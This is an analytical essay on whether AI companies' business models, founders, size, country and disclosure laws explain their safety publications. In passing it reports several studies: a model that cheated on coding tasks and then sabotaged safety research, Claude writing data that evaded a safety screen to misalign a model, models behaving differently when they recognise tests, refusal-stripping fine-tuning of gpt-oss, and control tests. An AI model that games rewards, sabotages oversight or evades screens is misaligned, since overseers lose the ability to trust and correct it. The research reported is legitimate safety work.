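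It would also help to know which studies a company started. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared published antidepressant trials with the records that drug companies had to file with the American regulator. Of 38 trials with positive results, 37 were published. Among the other 36 trials, 22 were not published and 11 were published in a form that made the results look positive. AI companies have no equivalent register. If they had to list major safety studies before knowing the results, outsiders could see whether those with unfavourable results went unpublished more often, though a register wouldn't reveal questions that lawyers had stopped researchers from studying in the first place.

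Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders different levels of access to companies' logs. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies would get some legal protection for what they shared, as banks do when they report suspicious transactions. This would reduce the liability risk of sharing, so that risk would no longer fully explain a company's refusal.

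Confidential access is also a useful test when a company cites commercial secrets, because a reader who doesn't build AI can't use them to compete. In November 2026, a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers, and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. Every extra reader adds some risk of a leak. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. In a letter with the same title, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), accepted the case against publishing the report but not the case against showing it to the committee in confidence, and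 asked for a copy by December 11.

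## Do publications change when the business model or its incentives change?

Companies with different business models also differ in founders, country, size and much else, which makes the effect of the business model hard to isolate. Following one company through a change is a stronger test because its history and much of its culture stay fixed. However, companies rarely change one thing at a time. Comparing the company with similar ones over the same period also helps. If it published five more papers a year after the change, and similar companies that didn't change each published four more, the change probably accounts for about one of the five.

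### Meta closes its models, then reopens some

Meta released the weights of its Llama models for years, but did not release those of Muse Spark when it launched the model in April 2026. Outside developers could use Muse Spark only if Meta selected them as partners for a private preview, which made it more proprietary than its rivals' paid models, as Fortune (2026) noted. By July, developers could use a newer version, Muse Spark 1.1, through an API (Fortune, 2026).

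Meta soon started to release weights again. In August it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model that can run on a home computer, under a licence with few restrictions (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). It planned to release more open models, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted lower American barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*). In September it released Muse Spark 1.3 but wouldn't say whether the weights would follow (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October it released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, under a licence that limits commercial use. Chen (2026) treats this as a change of direction in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with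 conditions*.

Meta therefore did not switch cleanly from open to closed. Its business model didn't really change either, because it earned almost all its revenue from advertising throughout. Its case can still test whether publications follow the decision to release weights.

The Future of Life Institute lists five safety publications by Meta in 2024, one in 2025 and three in the first five months of 2026. The number fell while Meta was still releasing Llama weights and rose around the launch of its closed model, so the move to a closed model doesn't seem to have reduced it. But chance could explain the whole pattern. If Meta had published at a steady rate over those 29 months, a given year would have had one publication or none about 11% of the time, and a given five-month period would have had at least three about 20% of the time.

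The subject of Meta's publications changed more clearly. In its Llama years, Meta mostly released tools for other companies to install. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026, spends more than 150 pages on Meta's own model, covering weapons, hacking, loss of control, flattery, deception and whether the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Meta couldn't rule out that the model would help with chemical or biological weapons, so it treated the model as high-risk until it had added safeguards. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. Meta then found that this recognition affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which Meta had relied on in deciding to launch.

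Some of the results are unflattering. Muse Spark scored 47.7 on a test of misbehaviour by AI agents, where lower is better, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Meta published this research just as it began to behave like a frontier-model firm, and it is the sort of research one would expect from such a firm.

But Meta had changed in other ways by then. In June 2025, it spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests models. It made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer and hired researchers on enormous pay packages, according to *Life After Llama*. Summer Yue, the contact for the Muse Spark report, had led safety research at Scale. Meta also tested Muse Spark with PropensityBench, which researchers from Scale and the University of Maryland helped develop (TRAILS's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New Multimodal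 AI Model*). A company that hires people who write safety evaluations will probably publish some, whether or not it releases its models' weights.

Regulation had changed too. California now requires large developers to publish safety information about their most advanced models, and European rules were taking effect. The day before Fortune reported the launch of Muse Spark, Meta updated its safety framework and promised a report for each frontier release, "closed or open". Meta would not have needed to promise reports for open models if closing the model had been the reason for them.

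Muse Spark Open was the first big test of that promise. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes extra safety training and links to detailed results in a model card, but says the full evaluation report would come "soon". The report on the closed Muse Spark also came after launch, by about three weeks, so the delay alone doesn't show that Meta takes less care with open models. The report on Muse Spark 1.1, however, has the same date as that model's public preview.

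The full report matters more for the open model. Meta's safeguards for the original Muse Spark included watching for people who repeatedly tried to misuse it, which doesn't work on downloaded copies.

Meta's stated philosophy would lead us to expect less of this work. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety and finds the talk of doom among AI developers surprising. A company guided only by that essay might have considered releasing model weights enough of a contribution.

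### OpenAI releases weights

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in August 2025, when it released two gpt-oss models, its first large language models with open weights since GPT-2 in 2019. Its business model hardly changed, because it still earned its money by selling access to closed models. But it could not monitor every use of the gpt-oss models or withdraw them after release.

Before the release, its researchers asked how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. In earlier open releases, including Llama 3, developers had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which reveals little about what someone could do after altering the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore simulated a skilled and well-funded attacker. They removed the larger model's refusals and trained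 it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

The altered model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on most tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" threshold for dangerous abilities in both subjects. Another open model already did about as well as gpt-oss on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models but wouldn't advance them much. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed that the model stayed below the threshold.

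The conclusion was convenient for a company that wanted to release the model, and Wallace and colleagues say it contributed to the decision to do so. But they didn't give the competing open models the same harmful training, which should have made gpt-oss look more dangerous. They also admit that a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model, and that the results are noisy. Most importantly, they warn that if every developer shows only that its model is slightly more dangerous than the last one, the small increases could add up to a dangerous level.

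OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss's weights seems to have led it to publish research on what happens when outsiders retrain the model. It would have had little reason to study this if it had kept the weights private. It had done something similar in 2019, when Irene Solaiman and colleagues published a report on GPT-2's possible misuse. The report included work by outsiders who had fine-tuned the model to produce extremist propaganda.

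Releasing weights can't be the whole explanation, though. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had the same reason to run such a study, and Casper and colleagues found no sign of one in the documentation of those companies' leading models. OpenAI already had a framework with thresholds and staff to test models against them. In July 2025 it had also started treating ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology, so it would probably have examined its next release closely anyway.

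The study measured the problem but didn't solve it. Wallace and colleagues thought future open releases would probably need new methods, such as ways to prevent harmful retraining. Open-weights firms have mostly left this tamper-resistance research to others. The release also didn't lead to more publications. The Future of Life Institute lists nine for OpenAI in 2025, down from 12 the year before.

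### Google DeepMind after the merger

In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and assigned the combined group to build Gemini. If closer ties to products reduce safety publishing, Google DeepMind's safety output should have fallen relative to its rivals'.

The Future of Life Institute's list starts in January 2023, so it covers almost nothing from before the merger. But research takes months, and many papers published in 2023 must have been started before the merger, so that year can serve as a rough baseline. The table compares the change at Google DeepMind with the average change at Anthropic and OpenAI, and scales the first five months of 2026 up to a full year.

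| Change in yearly publications | Google DeepMind | Average of Anthropic and OpenAI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | −4 | +10 | −14 |
| 2025 to 2026 | +8 | +1 | +7 |

The first row is consistent with the merger having reduced safety publishing, though part of the difference comes from OpenAI, which had only two publications in 2023, so its count could hardly fall. The second row fits less well with a lasting effect, because Google DeepMind was publishing at a higher rate in 2026 than in 2023, even though it was more closely tied to products.

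The publication rules that the Financial Times reported in April 2025 might partly explain both rows. A six-month embargo delays some papers until the next year, so it could have lowered the 2025 count and raised the 2026 count. Nobody outside Google DeepMind knows how many safety papers it affected, if any. The Institute's staff, who took over the list in mid-2025, may also have counted the company's papers more generously than Stein-Perlman did.

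The other count that covers these years, by Delaney and colleagues, probably understates what Google DeepMind published after the merger. Arthur Conmy, of the company's interpretability team, wrote in a reply to Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about that count, that the study had missed about half of the team's output. He listed three papers, and two more that would qualify under a broader definition, all five from April 2023 or later. Delaney replied that the study's searches hadn't picked them up. He decided not to add them, because correcting the list for one company would have made it less consistent.

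The merger made the laboratory much larger, so it would be useful to know whether safety research shrank relative to the number of researchers, even if the number of papers stayed constant. But many of the people who came from Google Brain had never worked on safety, so this ratio would fall even if the safety team carried on exactly as before.

The merger was also Google's response to ChatGPT, which put pressure on every large developer at once and made safety research more prominent, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Comparing Google DeepMind with Anthropic and OpenAI removes some of ChatGPT's effect, but both companies were growing quickly from a small base. The evidence is too weak to show that the merger reduced Google DeepMind's safety publishing, although it could have delayed some of it.

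### Advertising and a stock-market listing

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Advertising brings in more money when people spend more time with a product, so OpenAI has a new reason not to publish evidence that heavy use harms users. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI that month, warned in the New York Times that advertising could push the company to repeat Facebook's mistakes.

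The Future of Life Institute lists five OpenAI publications from January to May 2026, a slightly faster rate than in 2025. The list covers extreme risks, so it is weak evidence about research on loneliness, flattery and persuasion, which are the worries about advertising. A better test would be whether OpenAI repeats its 2025 studies of emotional reliance and suicidal conversations now that it earns advertising money from some users. A few months of publications can't show whether advertising has changed OpenAI's research, particularly as the company may have started the studies before it had any advertisements.

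It is also too early to tell how Anthropic's stock-market listing affects what it publishes. The Institute's count ends in May, and Anthropic was still amending its listing documents in November. It isn't obvious whether a listing would increase or reduce publication. Shareholders can sue a company that hides an important risk, which encourages disclosure. But American companies about to sell shares must be careful about anything that looks like promotion, and lawyers may want to review research posts before publication. Anthropic redacted an unusually large amount of METR's assessment during this period, but it cited competition, not the listing, as the reason.

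### The 2024 forecasts

Forecasts can also test the effect of incentives, because forecasters can't adjust them to fit the results. In September 2024, Delaney and colleagues used their analysis of reputation, regulation and usefulness to make what they called tentative predictions about where companies would do more research. They didn't expect companies' incentives to shift strongly towards three neglected topics, and suggested that these might progress slowly without outside funding.

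One was model organisms of misalignment, which are models deliberately made misaligned so that researchers can study them. Delaney and colleagues thought this work would do little for a company's products, and that news of it could alarm the public, encourage regulation and create legal trouble. Another was multi-agent safety, which concerns harm from interactions between AI systems, such as pricing programs that learn to collude. When several companies' systems cause harm together, it's hard to know whom to blame, so no company gains much by preventing it. The last was safety by design, the search for kinds of AI that are safer than today's neural networks, ideally with mathematical proof. Any product is a long way off, and the resulting systems might be less capable.

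| Topic | Papers, January 2022 to July 2024 | Company work since then | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model organisms | 1 of 80 | At least four substantial studies by Anthropic and OpenAI | Wrong |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Several papers, mostly from Google DeepMind | Partly wrong |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little, and nothing that replaces neural networks | Right so far |

The third column comes from examples and not from a repeat of the original search, so it gives only a minimum.

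The forecast about model organisms failed quickly. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. That November, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, showed that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks could go on to sabotage safety research. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also studied models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

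The most recent example is *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), by Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic. They told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen but still make a small research model misaligned, and let it practise against the screen. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by writing fiction and role-play.

Google DeepMind's researchers have also worked on model organisms, but often as co-authors on outsiders' papers, which wouldn't count for the company under the original rules. All three companies now mentor outside researchers on the subject, according to the Future of Life Institute. Delaney and colleagues rightly added a caveat that Anthropic had pioneered this research and might continue it even against its commercial interests, but they added none for OpenAI.

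Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published papers on multi-agent safety in 2025, covering economies of AI agents and the possibility that very capable AI could emerge from many cooperating systems instead of a single model. Microsoft released a simulated marketplace in which agents buy and sell, and found that some of the agents were easy to manipulate. Meta published a safety report on a version of Muse Spark that coordinates several agents at once, focusing on the additional risk from this coordination and from longer reasoning. Delaney and colleagues had expected multi-agent safety to become more relevant as companies built agents, and had singled out DeepMind as already interested. But they overestimated how much unclear blame would matter, because companies now run teams of their own agents and are solely responsible when one of those teams fails.

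Research on safety by design has developed roughly as predicted. The closest recent work keeps the neural network and puts something safer around it. For example, in 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, described ordinary software that limits what an AI agent can do after it reads untrusted text. The most ambitious research still depends on outside funding, such as the £59 million that the British government's research agency ARIA committed to AI with safety guarantees.

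This correct prediction is weak evidence for the theory, because someone who knew nothing about incentives could have guessed that topics with few papers would continue to have few, and would have scored the same on all three.

A fourth forecast is more informative because it predicted growth from nothing. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on control, which limits the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned. They expected more company papers if outsiders showed that control was promising. The main commercial benefit they saw was that control might let a company use a model it didn't fully trust. The forecast was close to what happened. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents, Google DeepMind made monitoring half of its plan for misalignment, and Meta tested Muse Spark on SHADE-Arena, a control test that Anthropic's researchers helped create.

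The failure on model organisms has two possible explanations. One is that Delaney and colleagues misjudged the incentives. Model organisms turned out to be useful for checking whether a company's own safety methods work. Marks and colleagues used one to test auditors, and Balcells Obeso and colleagues used one to test a screen for training data, which any developer might want. The publicity seems to have done Anthropic little harm. The effect on regulation was also uncertain from the start, as a reader of Stein-Perlman's post pointed out. If researchers struggled to build misaligned models, that would be evidence that alignment is easier than feared and a reason for less regulation.

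The other explanation is that incentives of this kind aren't decisive and Anthropic does the research because its staff think it's important. Delaney and colleagues left values out of their analysis, so they could have predicted this only by making Anthropic an exception.

The failed forecast counts against the 2024 estimate of the incentives. It doesn't refute the broader idea that companies respond to incentives, but a better estimate made afterwards doesn't support that idea either. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If model organisms are useful to anyone who trains powerful agents, Meta and xAI should start publishing studies of them too, even without hiring people from Anthropic. If the research depends on values, it should stay concentrated at Anthropic and move with its researchers when they leave.

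## Does the business model explain the differences better than its rivals?

Companies with different business models also differ in their founders, size, country and legal duties, any of which might explain their research better than the business model does. Two ways to compare these explanations are to check which of their predictions about research topics came true and how well each accounts for the number of publications.

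### Which predictions came true?

A dash in the table means the theory made no clear prediction. Google DeepMind and xAI have separate columns because their records differ so much.

| Research | Cloud-centric firms | Frontier-model firms | Google DeepMind | xAI | Open-weights firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | No data | Fits | Fits | Fails | – |
| Interpretability | Fails | – | Fits | Fails | – |
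| Misuse | – | Fits | Fits | Fails | Fits |
| Evaluation | – | Fits | Fits | Fails | – |
| Security tools and guard models | Fits | – | – | – | Fails |
| Tamper resistance | – | – | – | – | Fails |

Of the 16 predictions with enough data to test, nine were right and seven were wrong. Some of these results are debatable. xAI's result on evaluations would change if its system cards counted as research, and the open-weights firms' results would improve if DeepSeek's published filter instructions and Mistral's hosted moderation service counted as guard models. The interpretability prediction for cloud-centric firms was wrong because Microsoft built tools for looking inside other companies' models, which it had little reason to do under the theory.

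The frontier-model firms' three marks are generous, because the prediction was also that alignment, misuse and evaluation would make up a larger share of their safety research than of other companies'. Nobody has published figures that would settle this. Google DeepMind also works on all three subjects.

A much simpler rule does better than the business model on part of the table. The rule predicts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would publish on all four of the main subjects and that xAI would publish on none. It is right on all 11 of the marked predictions for those companies, while the business model is right on seven. But the simple rule can't explain why Microsoft gives away tools for attacking any vendor's model, or why Meta released guard models. The business model does best with research that is close to a product or depends on data that only the product generates, such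 as reports of misuse.

### How much of the variation does it explain?

The nine companies on the Future of Life Institute's list average 14.1 safety publications each. If you guessed 14.1 for every company, you would be 32 too low for Anthropic and 14 too high for Mistral. Squaring each error stops the positive and negative ones from cancelling out and makes large errors count for more. The nine squared errors add up to 2,805.

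If you know each company's business model, you can guess the average for its class instead:

| Class | Publications | Average | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model firms | 46, 28 | 37 | 81 + 81 = 162 |
| Conglomerates | 40, 0 | 20 | 400 + 400 = 800 |
| Open-weights firms | 9, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 2.6 | 41 + 2 + 20 = 63 |
| Total | | | 1,025 |

Grouping the companies by business model reduces the total squared error from 2,805 to 1,025, or by 63%. Statisticians call this percentage the share of variance explained. It would be 100% if the companies within each class had all published the same number, and zero if every class had the same average.

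This measure favors small classes because each class average includes the company it is meant to predict. The last column of the next table gives a stricter test that leaves that company out. It shows how much smaller the average error is than it would be using the average of all eight other companies.

| Grouping | Squared error left | Variance explained | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
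| Business model, with Meta as an open-weights firm | 1,025 | 63% | 16% |
| Business model, with Meta as a conglomerate | 1,055 | 62% | 29% |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind against the rest | 237 | 92% | 68% |
| The same three and xAI against the rest | 1,314 | 53% | 40% |
| American-owned companies against the rest | 1,567 | 44% | 33% |

The third grouping comes from Delaney and colleagues, who note that a wish to reduce large-scale risks from AI was an important motive in founding Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. This grouping explains far more than the business model does, even though it uses two groups instead of three. But Elon Musk had warned about AI for years before he founded xAI, so one could reasonably put xAI with the other three. That reduces the variance it explains to 53%, below the business model's 63%, although it still does better than the business model on the stricter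 test.

The result depends heavily on xAI. The difference between xAI and Google DeepMind accounts for 800 of the 1,025 points of squared error that the business model leaves unexplained. Without xAI, the business model and the founders' motives each explain 91% of the variance. The business model's figure is partly automatic, because removing xAI leaves Google DeepMind alone in its class, so the class average matches it exactly.

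Nine companies are too few for much confidence in any of these percentages. There are 378 ways to sort nine companies into two pairs and a group of five, and 29 of them (8%) explain at least as much variance as the business model does. No other division of the nine into two groups explains more than 92%, so anyone who looked at the totals first and wanted the best-fitting split would have chosen the founders' grouping. The four business-model categories were also defined after some of the totals were known.

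The list has no cloud-centric firm either. If Microsoft and Amazon each had five publications on it, the business model would explain 65% of the variance, and grouping firms by their founders' motives would still explain about 92%. If each had 40, the business model would explain 74% and the founders' motives 39%. Five is more likely than 40, given Microsoft's poor score on AI Lab Watch's scorecard. But the founders' motives would be a poor explanation of ETO's broader count, in which both cloud companies have far higher totals than Anthropic and OpenAI.

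### Founders and employees

Delaney and colleagues chose the three companies because they were the leading developers, and didn't assess the founders of the other six. These three are also the only companies on the list for which the Future of Life Institute found programmes to mentor outside safety researchers. Any label that applies only to these three companies explains 92% of the variance, so the figure can't show that the founders' motives are the reason.

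The timing of publication is better evidence. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential paper on training AI from human preferences, years before either company had a chatbot to sell. His five co-authors included Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind; Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic; and Jan Leike, who has worked at all three companies. Because the companies share so many people and ideas, they are not really three independent cases.

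The founders' motives may even have helped produce the business model. OpenAI began as a nonprofit because its founders wanted to avoid commercial pressure, and later set up a for-profit company to raise money. If people who worry about advanced AI decide they must build it themselves, they need a great deal of money, and selling access to their models is an obvious way to earn it. Their concern would then lead to both the safety research and the business model, and the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

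A company's stated purpose may not last. In April 2023, xAI became a benefit corporation, with the legal purpose of having a positive effect on society and the environment. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI quietly gave up that status in May 2024, but still described itself in court as one from November 2024 until at least May 2025.

Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI are now public benefit corporations. Anthropic also has a trust whose five members have no financial stake in the company and can eventually choose most of its board. Either arrangement could protect unprofitable research, but the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of selling models, because the same two companies are benefit corporations and sell models. Google DeepMind has published 40 papers with neither arrangement.

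Strauss and colleagues think both commercial incentives and a philosophy concerned with existential risk shape what companies study. They trace alignment and evaluation research to that philosophy. This seems right about how the research began, but the philosophy seems to explain misuse reports less well, because those depend on having customers to monitor. Their study doesn't measure how much each cause contributes.

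### Size

A larger laboratory can spare more people for safety research, and a very small one may have nobody to spare. Size may partly explain some of the zeros, but it poorly explains the differences between the larger companies.

OpenAI earned much more than Anthropic in 2025, but the Future of Life Institute lists nine safety publications from OpenAI for that year and 20 from Anthropic. Strauss and colleagues count almost the same number of generative AI papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but the institute lists 46, 28 and 9 safety publications from them over a later period. Strauss and colleagues probably undercount Meta's papers, but correcting this would make Meta look larger and its nine safety publications even harder to explain by size. Google has about 15 times as many generative AI papers as Anthropic but fewer safety publications on the institute's list.

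Size may also be a result of the business model. A company that sells a popular model can afford more researchers, and a conglomerate can pay for them out of its other profits. In that case, a comparison that controlled for size would also remove some of the business model's effect on research.

### Access to the most capable models

Some safety research needs a very capable model. For example, researchers can't study how well a model finds unknown software flaws unless it can find some. Outsiders often can't get the access they need. In November 2026, OpenAI restricted a cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026).

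The companies with the best models are therefore mostly the ones that publish the most about safety. But the open-weights firms' models aren't very far behind in capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the four strongest models on September 1, 2026 were closed and the next four were open, and that open models reach a given level of capability about four months after closed ones.

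A four-month delay can't explain the gap in publications. By the end of May 2026, a company exactly four months behind Anthropic would have published as much as Anthropic had by the end of January, which was at least 38 publications. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have none. The delay may have been longer in earlier years, but much useful safety research doesn't need the best model. Many interpretability researchers work on small models whose weights are public.

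xAI is another counterexample. It had a model near the frontier by 2025, and could have studied it as closely as Anthropic studied Claude.

Access to strong models is the rival explanation most likely to be a result of the business model itself. A company that earns its money by selling its own model has to keep that model close to the best available, while a company that sells advertising or rents out computers can survive with a weaker one. Access to strong models probably helps explain why frontier-model firms publish so many evaluations of dangerous abilities, but it may also be how the business model affects what they publish.

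### Country

American-owned companies account for 123 of the 127 publications on the Future of Life Institute's list. These companies include Google DeepMind, which is based in London. If it counted as British, a company's country would explain 11% of the variance instead of 44%.

Country and business model are hard to separate because all the frontier-model firms and conglomerates on the list are American-owned, while four of the five open-weights firms are Chinese or French. Meta, the only American open-weights firm, has the most publications of the five, as one would expect if country mattered. But one company is weak evidence, and Meta is also by far the richest of them.

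A company's country does not explain the range within the United States, from none at xAI to 46 at Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to one American, one Chinese and one European company, and concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem. Three Chinese companies are in the top ten of ETO's broader count, so Chinese companies don't seem generally unwilling to publish safety research. They may differ from American companies in which subjects they consider important. American AI companies also hire from a community, centred on San Francisco and London, that has worried about misaligned AI for two decades.

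A company's country can also influence its business model. A Chinese developer may find it easier to win foreign users by giving away a model than by asking them to send their data to servers in China.

### Laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, publish a report on each new frontier model, and report serious incidents. The largest developers must also review their frameworks every year. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

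These laws give companies a lot of discretion. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the supporting evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) complains that developers write most of the disclosures themselves and that no state law sets a safety standard a model must meet before release.

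The European Union's code of practice calls for companies to send detailed reports on the risks of advanced models to the EU's AI Office, but they don't have to make most of the contents public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral among the companies that had signed the whole code, and Meta among those that hadn't. Mistral has no publications on the Future of Life Institute's list and Meta has nine, so signing the code doesn't lead a company to publish this kind of research.

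The Institute found that China has guidance that AI must remain under human control, but no binding rules on preparing for extreme risks. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have signed voluntary commitments that include disclosing how they manage safety, but none has published its own framework. The Institute criticises them for deferring to the government on extreme risks. Companies that expect the state to decide what is safe may see less reason to publish their own safety research.

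Timing is the strongest evidence that the laws don't explain the gap in research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had 90% of the publications on the list at the end of 2024, before SB 53 and the European code existed, and still had 90% at the end of May 2026. The laws also mostly require frameworks and model reports, which the list doesn't count.

The laws may better explain those documents. All five American-owned companies on the list have published safety frameworks, and none of the other four has. The laws can't be the only cause, since Anthropic published its first framework in 2023, before they passed, but they may make it harder for a company to stop publishing one.

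Disclosure laws are a rival explanation for what companies publish, but business interests can partly shape those laws. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 lost some safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. The law's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so commercial success helps determine who has to disclose the most.

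### What the Transparency Index found

The Transparency Index compares companies by business model, using 100 yes-or-no questions about what each has made public. It classes a company as business-to-business if it has only a service through which developers can use its main model, as a consumer company if it has only a consumer app, and as a hybrid if it has both.

| Type of company | Scores out of 100 | Average |
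|---|---|---|
| Business-to-business | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Amazon 39 | 68 |
| Hybrid | Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, xAI 14 | 30 |
| Consumer | Meta 31, Midjourney 14 | 23 |

This grouping explains about 63% of the variance in the scores, the same share that the four business models explain in safety publications. The other three business-to-business companies average 59, so the result doesn't depend on IBM alone. Moving Anthropic to the business-to-business group, which would make sense given where its revenue comes from, lowers the share only to 62%.

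Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they build the model into their own products and take on some of its risks. Someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday has little use for a list of training data sources. This explanation is reasonable, but Amazon scored lower than Anthropic and Google, and Microsoft declined to take part. One of the companies that declined said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company that sells to businesses, which is almost the opposite of the explanation.

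Willingness to take part also affected the scores. All four business-to-business companies prepared their own reports for the Index, while only Google, OpenAI and Meta did so among the other nine. The researchers compiled the remaining reports from public information and could easily have missed something. But among the companies that prepared their own reports, the business-to-business average is still 68, against 36 for the other three. Participation therefore doesn't explain most of the gap.

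Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) concludes that the scores mainly reflect how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than industry-wide incentives. The wide range of scores supports this but doesn't rule out the business model, since an incentive could affect companies that sell to businesses without affecting the whole industry.

Disclosure and research are different outcomes. A company discloses what it already knows, such as how much electricity it used or who supplied its data. IBM earned credit for revealing that one of its Granite models cost about $10 million to build, which is useful to know but doesn't help anyone detect a deceptive model. Research has to find out something new, which can take a team months and may fail. A company can do well at one without the other. Anthropic leads the Future of Life Institute's list of safety publications,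 but it earned at most three of the Index's 34 points for disclosing how it builds its models.

The gap between types of company also changes on questions closer to safety research. On the questions about how a company reduces its model's risks, Anthropic, OpenAI and IBM each earned 80% of the points, AI21 Labs and Amazon 60%, and Writer 40%. The business-to-business companies' largest advantage is in disclosing the data, computing and other ingredients of a model. Their customers may want this information, and frontier-model firms have strong competitive reasons to hide it.

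Eight companies appear in both the Index and the Future of Life Institute's list. Their disclosure scores and publication counts tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.87 (1 would be a perfect straight line). Some companies may be more willing to share information of every kind, but the Index's company types can't explain why, because seven of the eight are hybrids, with between zero and 46 safety publications each, and the other is Meta. The classification explains 63% of the variance in disclosure across 13 companies, but only 2% of the variance in safety publications across these eight.
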